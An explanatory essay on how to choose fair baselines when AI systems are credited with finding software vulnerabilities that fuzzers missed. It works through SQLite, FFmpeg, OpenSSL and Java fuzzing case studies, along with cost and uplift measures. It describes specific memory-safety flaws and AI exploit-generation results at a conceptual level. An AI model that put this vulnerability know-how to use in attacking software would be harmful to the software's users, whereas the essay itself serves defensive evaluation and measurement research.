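# Choosing fair baselines when AI is credited with beating existing tools

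## What does it mean to say that AI found what existing tools missed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now find flaws in software, prove mathematical theorems and advise people on laboratory methods. Their developers often describe these results by comparing them with what came before. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model from the AI company Anthropic had found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". This implies both that the AI found a real flaw and that the older programs and the people would not have found it. The second claim needs a comparison with a baseline, which is the tool, person or procedure used to represent work done without the AI.

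Software security supplies much of the vocabulary, so its tools come first.

### The tools

A fuzzer is a program that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Some fuzzers generate inputs at random. Others, like the LLVM compiler project's *libFuzzer*, are coverage-guided. They track which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach somewhere new, and alter those to make more. The libFuzzer documentation includes a toy program that crashes only when its input begins with "HI!". About one in 16.8 million random three-byte strings would crash it. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs far fewer tries because it keeps any input starting with "H" and builds on it. In the documentation's sample run, the last progress line before the crash comes at input 1,832.

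Someone first has to write a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes the generated bytes to one part of the program. The target determines which code the fuzzer can reach. LLVM advises keeping targets narrow, with one for each file format a library can read. Some software needs more preparation. PNG images, for example, contain checksums, and if a program rejects every input with a wrong checksum, the fuzzer has trouble reaching the code after that check. Developers may therefore build a version with the check turned off. Because this preparation varies, saying that a library was fuzzed can describe very different amounts of testing.

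Many memory errors do not crash a program immediately. The program keeps running with damaged data, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes misses the error. A detector such as LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* adds checks when the program is compiled. These stop the program at the first bad access, such as a read past the end of a block of memory or the use of memory that the program has already released. The checks typically halve the program's speed, and they should not raise false alarms. The detector is therefore a good way to compare methods, because an input that triggers it has exposed a real error whether a fuzzer, an engineer or an AI produced the input. However, it detects only memory errors, so it would not catch a flaw like a missing password check.

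Static analyzers examine source code without running the program. Porkoláb (2024) describes one common technique, symbolic execution, in which the analyzer replaces each unknown value with a symbol and follows the calculation along many possible paths. Following every path is intractable. LLVM's *Clang Static Analyzer* can take much longer to check a program than it takes to compile it, and it sometimes flags correct code. These false warnings complicate any count of what an analyzer "found", because a tool may detect a real flaw that then stays in the program for years if nobody reads the list of mostly false warnings that includes it.

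A language model usually works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its output. Carlini and colleagues used a fairly simple one. The model first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the most promising, and could read the code, run the program and add debugging tools before writing a report. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

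The two sides of "AI versus existing tools" can overlap. Google (2024) announced 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects that fuzzers had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours, and credited AI with finding them. The AI wrote and improved the fuzz targets, and a conventional fuzzer then ran them. One of the bugs was in a function that already had a human-written target. Such a target can miss bugs because running a line of code once does not test it under every setting. Since the AI was directing the fuzzer, this result is not a comparison of AI with fuzzing.

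### Uplift, and the half of it that nobody observes

Uplift is the result with the AI minus the result that people would have reached without it, by the same goal and measure. The general form is much older than AI. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, begins with a unit $u$, which could be one particular version of a software library. Let $t$ be a search with the AI, $c$ the alternative, and $Y$ the outcome, such as the number of confirmed flaws. The effect of $t$ is

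$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and it is an effect relative to $c$. In Holland's words, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". Swap in a different $c$ and the effect changes, although the AI has done exactly what it did before.

Only one of the two outcomes happens, because the AI either searched the library this spring or did not. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways around it, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

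One way to learn the missing outcome works well for machines. A person who flicks a light switch can say what the room would have looked like otherwise by assuming that the lamp behaves the same from one minute to the next and that an earlier flick has no lasting effect on it. Holland calls these assumptions temporal stability and causal transience. Software meets them unusually well. An engineer can take a copy of the library from before the AI's search, flaws included, and run a fuzzer on it today, because neither time nor the AI's search has changed the copy. Fuzzers involve chance, so it may take more than one run to learn what the fuzzer would have found.

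An engineer who has read a bug report cannot go looking for the same bug afresh. Holland's statistical solution is to assign many people at random to work with or without the AI, then compare the averages. This estimates an average effect, which may differ greatly from the effect on any one person. A language model trained after a flaw became public may likewise reproduce it from its training data instead of finding it, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues turned to flaws that nobody had yet reported. Anyone who later tests a second model on those flaws has to make sure that its training ended before the reports came out.

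The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses: the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to malicious actors, and the AI company OpenAI has applied it to changes from one model version to the next. The guidelines offer reviewers a template for a well-formed claim, which includes the blank "compared with [counterfactual]". If a claim leaves this blank empty, the size of the uplift is undefined. Uplift can also be zero or negative, despite the name.

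### Four candidates for the missing outcome

The easiest baseline to use is the historical record, which shows whether anyone had reported the flaw before. Checking it requires only a search of past reports, not an experiment. But for a list of new flaws, this baseline is always zero, because any flaw already reported would not be on the list. The uplift therefore equals the length of the list, regardless of what produced it. A fuzzer that found a dozen new flaws would get the same score as an AI that found a dozen.

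A stricter baseline is to rerun the older tool on the same target with the same budget and see whether it finds what the AI found. The record of past finds can't show this, because a missing find may mean that the tool failed or that nobody ran it on the right code.

Another possible baseline is a skilled person using the older tools. Someone has to choose a fuzzer's targets and read a static analyzer's warnings, so comparing AI with a tool that has no competent user is somewhat artificial. But it is hard to say which tools count as older. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running trials of AI assistance. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured benefit is "always relative to something". Even plain web search is now hard to classify. *STREAM (ChemBio)*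 (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that AI built into search engines can reach participants who are supposed to be working without it.

The last candidate baseline is an older or cheaper AI model in the same scaffold. Carlini and colleagues ran a comparison of this type alongside their historical claim. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits (attacks that use a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with the newer Mythos Preview, it produced 181. This is much stronger evidence than the absence of earlier reports, because both models attempted the same task. However, it doesn't show what a skilled person would have managed.

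### An invented example: twelve flaws

Suppose an AI searches an image-processing library and reports 12 flaws, all real and new. The developers then try the alternatives on an untouched copy. A properly aimed fuzzer finds 5 of the 12, an engineer with good tools finds 8, and last year's model in the same scaffold finds 10.

| Baseline | Flaws found without the new AI | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
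| Historical record | 0 | 12 | undefined |
| Fuzzer, properly aimed | 5 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Engineer with tools | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Last year's model, same scaffold | 10 | 2 | 1.2 |

A press release could truthfully report any of the four uplifts, and the first is both the largest and the easiest to obtain.

The last column is included because some researchers divide the result with AI by the result without it, while others subtract. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes this ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, since a ratio has no units and can be compared across very different tasks. When the unaided result is zero, the paper treats the ratio as infinite and as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. That interpretation makes sense if someone tried without AI and failed. In the historical record, however, a zero may only mean that nobody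 looked, so the same interpretation would turn every new bug into a warning. Subtraction has a different weakness, which is that it gives 2 both for a gain from 0 to 2 and for a gain from 10 to 12.

The example also assumes that the alternatives find nothing outside the AI's twelve flaws. If the fuzzer also finds 4 flaws that the AI overlooked, its total rises to 9. When the goal is to find as many flaws as possible, the uplift then drops from 7 to 3, even though the fuzzer still misses 7 of the AI's flaws. Severity can instead make a small uplift more important. If the two flaws that last year's model missed are the only ones that let an attacker take over a machine, finding those two may matter more than finding the other ten. This is why the definition includes the phrase "by the same goal and measure".

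### Who is asking

Paskov and colleagues conclude that the right comparison depends on the research question and on the decision the answer will inform. People with different questions or decisions can therefore need different numbers about the same twelve flaws.

A maintainer with a budget should compare the AI with whatever else the money would buy. If that is a few weeks of an engineer's time, the relevant uplift is 4, which the maintainer should weigh against the difference in cost. For a maintainer who already pays for last year's model, the uplift is 2. If nobody would have looked at all, as with much volunteer-run software, the uplift is 12. The historical record can therefore be the right baseline, because it measures what changed for this project. It does not show that older tools were incapable of the same thing, though readers tend to take it that way.

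A body judging new risk needs to know who gains an ability and what they could do before. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the middle of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed date guards against what one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's model finds two more flaws than the last, going from 10 to 12, 14 and 16, while the fuzzer finds 5. Each release adds only 2 over its predecessor, but the uplift over the fuzzer climbs from 5 to 11. A fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated, though, as attackers get newer tools. An attacker who already has last year's model gains only the 2 from a new release, and a regulator deciding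 whether to hold that release back needs to know that.

The choice of person matters as much as the choice of date. The engineer in the example finds 8 flaws without the AI, but a novice with the same fuzzer might find 1, and if the AI needs no expert help, the novice's uplift is 11. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They don't report how many overnight attempts produced nothing, and no similar engineers worked without the model for comparison, so the anecdote suggests a large uplift for novices but doesn't measure it.

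To find out which component caused a result, a scientist has to change one thing at a time. The comparison with last year's model changes only the model and keeps the scaffold fixed, so 2 of the 12 flaws can be attributed to the newer model. Measuring the scaffold's contribution requires another run, with the new model and no scaffold, so the other 10 flaws can't yet be credited to the scaffold. When people work with the AI, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with their usual tools, the AI alone, and the two together. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers can't distinguish a team that merely passes on the model's answer from one whose own judgement improved it.

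## Had the older tool ever been aimed at the same target?

When an AI finds a flaw in software that fuzzers have tested for years, the fuzzers may never have run the faulty code, so the discovery alone doesn't show that they could not have found it. Much of this testing comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs fuzzers continuously on more than 1,300 open-source projects. A project can be enrolled even if its fuzzers test only a small part of its code.

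GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that in December 2024 a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. GStreamer had two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. The PDF library Poppler had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage, but the researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that comes with Ubuntu's document viewer and that the OSS-Fuzz build left out. Some enrolled projects aren't fuzzed at all because they fail to compile.

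All of these gaps come from configuration, the choices people make before a run: which targets exist, which parts of the program the build includes, and how large an input may be. A tool's limits are the failures that remain once those choices are sensible. If the settings allow the fuzzer to try the fatal input and it still almost never produces it, that is a limit. We can learn much about fuzzing as a method only from a miss of that kind.

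A single line of code can keep a fuzzer from reaching a bug. In late 2023 Galloway, a security engineer writing for Google's Project Zero, found an arithmetic overflow in dav1d, a video decoder that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. The fuzz target rejected frames larger than 4096×4096 pixels, although dav1d itself has no such limit by default on 64-bit machines. When Galloway deleted the line that set the limit and ran the multithreaded version of the target with a detector for arithmetic errors, the fuzzer triggered the overflow. The limit was reasonable, because OSS-Fuzz offers only 2.5 GB of memory and huge frames use it up. If an AI had found the bug first, its developers could have truthfully said that continuous fuzzing had missed it.

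### SQLite: a new bug in code that the fuzzers did not run

In 2024, Google Project Zero, working with Google DeepMind, announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in the database engine SQLite. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

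SQLite identifies a table's columns by number and uses −1 for the row's built-in ID. A function in the generate_series extension treated that −1 as an ordinary column number, so a single short query could make it write to memory just before the start of an array.

The query is simple, so the team asked why fuzzers had not found the bug. The main OSS-Fuzz build did not include the extension. A second target contained the function, but in an older version without the bug. SQLite's developers also had a configuration for fuzzing the same command-line program that Big Sleep tested, but hardly anyone seemed to use it. The bug was also new, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Most of SQLite's long history of fuzzing therefore ran on code that didn't contain the bug, so that history has almost no bearing on it.

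Project Zero then reran the older tool, aiming AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, at the command-line program. The team checked that the starting inputs contained the two relevant keywords. After 150 CPU-hours, about six days on one processor core, AFL had not found the bug. Adding the keywords to the dictionary AFL uses to alter inputs did not help. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to one that triggers the bug, because code coverage gave it little guidance. A query about the row ID probably runs much the same code as a query about any other column, so coverage gives AFL no basis for keeping it.

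This is better evidence than the OSS-Fuzz record, but AFL was a weak baseline. It alters text more or less blindly, and SQLite's parser rejects most of the results as invalid SQL. Project Zero acknowledged this and said that a "target-specific fuzzer would be at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities. A fuzzer that builds queries from SQL's grammar would presumably generate conditions on the row ID often, but the team did not report running one. Big Sleep therefore found one flaw that OSS-Fuzz, as configured, and 150 hours of AFL had missed, but the team expected it to have no advantage over a fuzzer built for SQL.

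The two tools also started with different information. AFL got keywords, while Big Sleep got a list of recent changes to SQLite, which the team had filtered to remove trivial ones, and instructions to look for related problems. The change that led Big Sleep to the flaw was only loosely connected to it, but a list of recent changes still directs attention to new code, which fuzzers have had the least time to test.

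### FFmpeg: a fuzzer aimed at the right decoder

Configuration is harder to blame for the older tool missing the 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with finding. The flaw is in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16×16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups these into slices. To smooth the edge between two macroblocks, the decoder sometimes has to check whether both belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock.

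Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice here", but nothing stopped the slice counter from reaching that number or going past it. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty entry beyond the edge of the frame for a neighbour in the same slice and writes outside its memory. The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it. Carlini's fix, which appears in FFmpeg's *Commit graph* (2026) in March 2026, rejects slice numbers of 65,535 and above.

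Here the fuzzers were aimed at the right code. The OSS-Fuzz build script by Google (2016) creates a separate target for every decoder in FFmpeg, including H.264. Fuzzing was also still leading to fixes. FFmpeg's log lists ten fixes credited to continuous fuzzing between 6 and 15 March 2026, the same period in which Carlini's fix went in.

The next thing to check is whether the settings would have let a fuzzer try a file with 65,536 slices. The build script limits each input to 1,000,000 bytes, which leaves

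$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{65{,}536} \approx 15 \text{ bytes per slice.}$$

About four of these bytes mark where the slice begins and what type of data it holds. The other 11 should be just enough for a slice with one very simple macroblock. The instructions at the top of FFmpeg's *target_dec_fuzzer.c*, the source code for these targets, include an example command that limits each input to 100,000 bytes. That is about 1.5 bytes per slice, so anyone who copied the command could have run the fuzzer forever without finding the flaw.

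Frame size is a second limit. The target accepts frames of up to 4096×4096 pixels, which is 256×256, or 65,536, macroblocks. If every slice needs its own macroblock, only the largest allowed frame can trigger the flaw. A malformed file might get around this by assigning the same macroblock to several slices.

The target also stops after a set amount of decoding. Niedermayer (2019) proposed such a cap in *tools/target_dec_fuzzer* to reduce "uninteresting timeouts". The current cap for H.264 allows about 31 frames of the maximum size, so a single one fits. It is less clear whether the time limit allows one. GitHub puts typical limits at 1 to 10 milliseconds per input, which would probably be too short for such a frame, but libFuzzer's default is 20 minutes and the build script does not set a shorter limit. The script is old, though, and Google may have changed the settings since.

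So the public settings seem to have narrowly allowed the file, but it would be harder to produce. The fuzzer starts without sample videos, because the script's developers switched them off when the collection grew past 10 GB. It would then have to build up tens of thousands of valid slices with almost no sign of progress, since slice 30,001 runs the same code as slice 30,000. GitHub has a small example of the same problem, in which a function divides by zero when one value is exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without hitting the value. For the H.264 flaw, "missed by every fuzzer" does seem to describe a real weakness of coverage-guided fuzzing.

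Even this weakness depends partly on configuration. GitHub recommends "value coverage", which means adding code to the program so that the fuzzer counts different ranges of a chosen variable as different paths. If each range were twice as wide as the last, the fuzzer could get from one slice to 65,536 in 16 steps, keeping the longer file each time. But someone has to choose the slice counter from all the decoder's variables. GitHub says this choice depends mostly on experience, and a person who already suspects the slice counter has done much of the work of finding the bug.

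Anyone with the crashing file can easily settle whether the settings hid the flaw by running the file through the existing H.264 target. If the target crashes and the file is smaller than the input limit, the fuzzer could have found the flaw but didn't. If the target doesn't crash, its settings hid the flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) includes this kind of replay for a different FFmpeg flaw, in the Dirac video decoder, using that decoder's own OSS-Fuzz target. Carlini and colleagues describe no such replay for the H.264 flaw.

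### A generator built for H.264

A general-purpose fuzzer may be the wrong older tool here, as AFL was for SQL. H.264 packs its data so tightly that changing one value alters how the decoder reads everything after it, so a fuzzer that changes bytes at random mostly produces nonsense. *The Most Dangerous Codec in the World* (Vasquez, Checkoway and Shacham, 2023) presents a tool built for this problem, H26Forge, which unpacks a video into its separate values, lets the user change them, and packs them again correctly. It can also generate random videos. The results follow the grammar of H.264 but break its other rules, and a file containing a frame with an absurd number of slices is roughly of this type.

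H26Forge had already found a similar mistake elsewhere. Vasquez and colleagues played 67 batches of 100 random videos on a real and a virtual iPhone and found two bugs in Apple's video driver. In one, Apple's code stored the positions of certain marker bytes in an array with room for 256 but never checked the count against that limit. A random video is much more likely to exceed 256 by chance than to put 65,536 slices into one frame. H26Forge can generate longer videos, but they take more time. Its option for small videos, which makes generation much faster, limits frames to 128×128 pixels, or 64 macroblocks.

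H26Forge's documentation also lists a memory error that the tool found in FFmpeg as used by the media player VLC. However, VLC was using hardware acceleration, which passes most of the decoding to the graphics chip, so FFmpeg's own edge-smoothing code probably did not run. Once again, researchers had run a suitable tool on the right program but perhaps had not tested the faulty code.

H26Forge is a fairer baseline than a byte-changing fuzzer, as long as the experiment measures discovery. A researcher who already suspects the slice counter could write a script that builds the file that triggers the flaw, since one of the paper's example scripts alters every macroblock in a slice in 17 lines of code, but that would only confirm the suspicion. To measure discovery, someone who does not know about the flaw should choose the range of slice counts, generate random videos, and play them on an old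 copy of FFmpeg with AddressSanitizer. Until someone reports such a run, Mythos Preview's uplift over the best earlier H.264 tool is unknown. It could well be one flaw, because nothing steers a random generator towards 65,536 slices.

### Finding the flaw again after publication

Other tools can now detect the H.264 flaw, but this is weak evidence that they would have detected it before. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (Rawat, 2026) describes NeuroLog, a system that combines the model Claude Opus 4.6 with Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from stored ones by fixed rules. NeuroLog selected 16 of the 73 functions in a part of the decoder, and the model turned these into 2,489 facts, such as the type of each variable and the places where the code increases it. NeuroLog then used Datalog rules to find suspicious combinations,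 such as a counter that the code increases but never checks against an upper bound, and the model interpreted the 62 results.

Rawat already knew about the flaw because Anthropic had published it. The instructions directed the system to the H.264 decoder and told it to concentrate on mismatched number types and unbounded counters, which together cause the bug. Even so, the rules did not flag the slice counter, because they covered only variables local to one function and FFmpeg keeps this counter in a larger data structure. They flagged a different counter, and the model found the slice counter while reading the surrounding code.

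Rawat argues that neither the model nor the rules could have found the flaw alone. Mythos Preview found it without any Datalog, which counts against the claim about the model. That claim might still hold for Opus 4.6, and giving it the same instructions without the rules would test this. Rawat also plans a new rule for counters that collide with a marker value. If the rule finds unknown flaws in other projects, that will be much better evidence for the method than finding this one again.

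### When the AI writes the target

If fuzzers lack aim, an AI can help by aiming them. Google found the 26 vulnerabilities it announced in 2024 this way. Its model drafted a fuzz target, fixed the errors that stopped it from compiling, ran it briefly and corrected obvious mistakes, then ran it for longer and sorted through the crashes. The new targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In the most extreme case, coverage of a project already in OSS-Fuzz rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

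The best-known of the 26 is a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google believes the existing human-written targets could not have found it. If so, the AI's contribution was writing a new target. The uplift is one flaw compared with OpenSSL's existing fuzzing, and possibly none compared with an engineer who had written the same target.

Credit can be hard to assign even when an announcement names only the model. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) credits Mythos Preview with discovering a flaw in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders and describes the input that triggers it as "fuzzer-generated". An AI that can run programs can also run a fuzzer. When it does, a rerun without the fuzzer would show how much the model found by reading the code.

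### Who pays for the aiming?

A defender of the AI's record can reply that all this is too generous to the older tools. If nobody wrote the right target for OpenSSL in twenty years, then "a fuzzer would have found it" describes work that nobody did. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's computer emergency response team, says that fuzzing takes many hours of preparation before each run. Someone has to read the documentation, write the test program, set up the error detectors and later work out which crashes are new. A comparison that starts the fuzzer with a finished target leaves out most of the human labour.

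This reply is right, and it means the baseline takes more work than it first appears to. Before anyone has found the flaw, nobody knows which target to write. Suppose a library has 200 functions without targets, one of them contains the flaw, and each target takes five hours to write. An engineer who works through them in random order will need about 100 targets on average, or 500 hours. The comparison should count all of those hours, not just the five spent on the successful target. But the other targets may find other flaws, and those should count in the fuzzer's favor.

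But the number of years that code went unfuzzed doesn't show how much work fuzzing it would have taken. In dav1d, the missing work was deleting one line, and GStreamer's two fuzzers show how little attention a widely used project can get. Judging a claim that AI finds flaws that fuzzers can't requires an estimate of how many hours it would have taken to aim a fuzzer at the same code. Twenty years without a fuzz target could mean that writing one was very hard, or that it would have taken an afternoon and nobody did it.

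A fair comparison also counts the preparation people did for the AI. Big Sleep's team built the agent and sorted through SQLite's changes. Carlini and colleagues regularly test their models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, where people had already gotten the software to build for testing. One advantage of the AI is that the same simple scaffold works on many projects, whereas a fuzz target serves one part of one program.

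That advantage may not last in this form, because models are also making fuzz targets easier to write. CERT Polska's experimental system uses a language model to write targets and rewrite them when they stop reaching new code, and it has found vulnerabilities in Oracle's VirtualBox and the web firewall ModSecurity. A skilled fuzzing engineer in 2026 would probably use a model in the same way. Anyone who wants a baseline without AI therefore has to say whether a model may write the fuzzer's targets, since a fuzzer with AI-written targets could find many of the flaws an AI finds by reading code.

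## How can a fair budget be set for tools that work so differently?

Once an engineer has aimed a fuzzer at the right code, someone still has to decide how long to run it for a fair comparison with the AI. A comparison is compute-matched when both sides get the same budget in a stated unit. The unit is hard to choose because the tools use their budgets differently. A fuzzer uses almost all of its budget to run the program, often hundreds of times a second, whereas a language model uses most of its budget for reading and reasoning and runs the program only occasionally.

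### Choosing a unit

Program executions are a natural unit for setting equal budgets for two fuzzers, but they heavily favour an AI agent over a fuzzer. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) measured average speeds of about 17 to 600 inputs per second in fuzzing tests on Java libraries. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the AI agents tested produced 518 inputs in total across 22 projects. If both tools were limited to 518 inputs, a fuzzer running at 100 inputs per second would use up its budget in about five seconds.

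Giving each tool the same wall-clock time, the time between start and finish, favours tools that can use more machines at once. A fuzzer on 50 processor cores does about 50 times as much work in an hour as a fuzzer on one. A model runs on its provider's hardware, which the user never sees, and many copies can work in parallel. Two tools given three hours each can therefore use very different amounts of computing.

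Dollars put both sides on one scale and are usually the best unit for someone deciding what to buy. But prices change quickly, so a comparison in dollars needs a date and a price list. It can also mislead people who don't pay those prices. A university with idle servers can fuzz for little more than the cost of electricity but pays full price for a model, and OSS-Fuzz is free for the projects that Google accepts.

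A budget measured in engineer hours includes work that computing costs leave out, such as writing fuzz targets and reading reports, but it favours whichever tool somebody has already set up.

The unit used to set a budget can reverse a ranking, even when both tools use AI. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, built AFuzz, a scaffold that gives a model the report of an old bug and asks it to find similar ones. They tested it on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and compared a version with four specialised agents working in sequence to one with a single agent that did everything. With $1,000 each, the single agent found 8 bugs and the four-agent version found 3. With 100 old reports each, the four-agent version found 9 bugs and the single agent found 8, but the four-agent version cost $2,846 and the single agent cost $1,189. The four-agent version studies each report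 more thoroughly, so it does better when there are few reports to work from but worse when money is limited.

These were single runs with small counts, and 9 to 8 is practically a tie. Park and Yun also reran both versions five times on reports that had led to 21 bugs. The four-agent version found the bug again in 32 of 105 attempts and the single agent in 25, so the small advantage per report may be real.

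### Why one budget is not enough

Even when the budget is measured in the right unit, comparing tools at a single budget can mislead, because they find things at different rates. One tool may find everything it can in the first hour, while another starts slowly and overtakes it on the second day. Plotting each tool's findings against budget shows this difference.

For fuzzers, the curve flattens quickly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes to find the same bugs again. Finding more bugs in the same time is much harder, because each further bug multiplies the number of machines needed. In their example, every new bug that someone wants to find within a day might take twice as many machines as the last. If $B_0$ is the current budget,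 finding $n$ more flaws at that rate costs

$$B = B_0 \times 2^n$$

so ten more flaws would cost about a thousand times as much.

A fuzzer tends to find the easy flaws first. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in ten thousand the second, and one in a hundred thousand the third. Each flaw then takes about ten times as long to find as the one before. Eventually the fuzzer reaches saturation, where it finds almost nothing new with more running time.

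Once a fuzzer's curve is flat, the exact budget matters less, since doubling it would barely change the result. The average cost per flaw is also a poor way to rank tools, because it rises the longer a fuzzer runs, and stopping a fuzzer early makes it look cheaper.

### Gondar against Jazzer

Fleischer and colleagues' system, Gondar, adds AI agents to Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java. They tested Jazzer with and without the agents and compared several budgets for each.

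Java largely prevents memory errors, so the flaws in the test mostly involve "sinks", places where a program does something risky, such as running a system command or opening a file. To find such a flaw, a tool first has to produce an input that reaches the sink. It then has to make the sink do something harmful, which Jazzer's built-in detectors confirm. Fleischer and colleagues call this second step exploiting the flaw, and a tool that reaches the sink can still fail at it.

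Gondar uses the static analyzer CodeQL to list possible sinks, then filters the list. In the run with OpenAI's GPT-5, filtering cut 8,262 candidates to 383 and kept 52 of the 54 real flaws. An exploration agent then reads the code between the fuzz target and each sink and writes a short Python script that builds an input to reach that sink. An exploitation agent takes inputs that reach a sink and revises them until they trigger a detector. Jazzer runs throughout and exchanges inputs with both agents.

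Fleischer and colleagues ran Jazzer by itself on two budgets. Each fuzz target got three cores for 12 hours (36 core-hours) in the small run and 50 cores for 24 hours (1,200 core-hours) in the large run. Jazzer exploited 8 of the 54 flaws both times. It reached 29 sinks in the large run, up from 26, but exploited none of the extra ones.

The curve is even flatter here than in Böhme and Falk's example. Multiplying the budget by 33 doubles it about five times, so one flaw per doubling would have meant about five more flaws. On half the fuzz targets, Jazzer reached 95% of its final code coverage within 15 minutes. The other half took longer, and about 30% of all targets took more than six hours, so stopping every run after 15 minutes would have been unfair to Jazzer.

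The costs below include both processor time, at Amazon's price of about five cents per core-hour, and model use.

| Configuration | Total cost | Flaws exploited | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 36 core-hours per target | $98 | 8 | $12.24 |
| Jazzer, 1,200 core-hours per target | $3,264 | 8 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B (open model) | $148 | 29 | $5.11 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 (open model) | $392 | 35 | $11.21 |
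| Gondar with GPT-5 | $2,429 | 37 | $66 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,051 | 41 | $74 |

The averages in the last column can be misleading. The small Jazzer run cost about as much per flaw as Gondar with GLM-5 and about a sixth as much as Gondar with Gemini, but it had already found nearly all the flaws it could. Someone who wanted a ninth flaw could have spent another $3,166 on Jazzer without finding it.

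The cost of each additional flaw is more informative. Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B cost $50 more than the small Jazzer run and exploited 21 more flaws, at about $2.40 each. Switching to GLM-5 added six flaws at about $41 each, and switching from GLM-5 to Gemini added six more at about $443 each. The AI's curve also flattens, although its points come from different models rather than one model running longer. All these models are now old, and newer ones would probably shift the whole curve.

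None of the budgets match exactly, but the exchange rate used to compare them matters much less when the tool with the smaller budget wins clearly, as it did here. With GLM-5, Gondar exploited more than four times as many flaws as the large Jazzer run for less than an eighth of the money. If processor time cost a tenth as much, the large Jazzer run would cost $326 and Gondar with GLM-5 about $304, and Gondar would still lead by 35 exploited flaws to 8.

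### What the agents and the fuzzer each contributed

With GPT-5, the full system reached 42 flaws and exploited 37. In ablations, which rerun the system with one component removed, it reached only 29 without the exploration agent and exploited only 18 without the exploitation agent. Those 18 are still ten more than Jazzer exploited alone, so giving a fuzzer inputs that reach the right code helps a lot even when no agent works on exploitation.

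Seven of the 37 flaws needed both the agents and the fuzzer, since they appear neither in Jazzer's own results nor among the exploits the agents produced directly. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, an account by Gondar's developers, gives an example from the Apache project ZooKeeper. The flaw lets an archive write files outside the intended folder when a program unpacks it. The exploitation agent made archives that were nearly right, and Jazzer altered them until one worked.

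More than seven of the 37 flaws may depend on both Jazzer and the agents. The agents' list comes from the full run, in which Jazzer also supplied inputs for the exploitation agent to work on. Without Jazzer, the agents would probably have found fewer flaws.

Spending a little of a fixed budget on fuzzing and the rest on a model should therefore beat spending it all on either, at least for flaws of this kind. Fuzzing accounts for only $98 of Gondar's bill, and on many targets Jazzer covers most of what it can within minutes.

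### Did the test suit Jazzer?

The choice of flaws favours Gondar. Fleischer and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. Nineteen of the 54 flaws come from public vulnerability records, and the researchers planted 15 more, modelled on real flaws. The other 20 come from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The competition's organisers also planted most of the flaws in its final.

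A planted flaw can be very easy to see in the code but very hard to reach by chance. The paper's main example is a back door in the automation server Jenkins. It opens only if a web request has a header called "x-evil-backdoor" whose value has the same cryptographic hash as a phrase written in the source code. A model can read the header's name and the phrase in the code, while a fuzzer that changes bytes at random has almost no chance of producing both.

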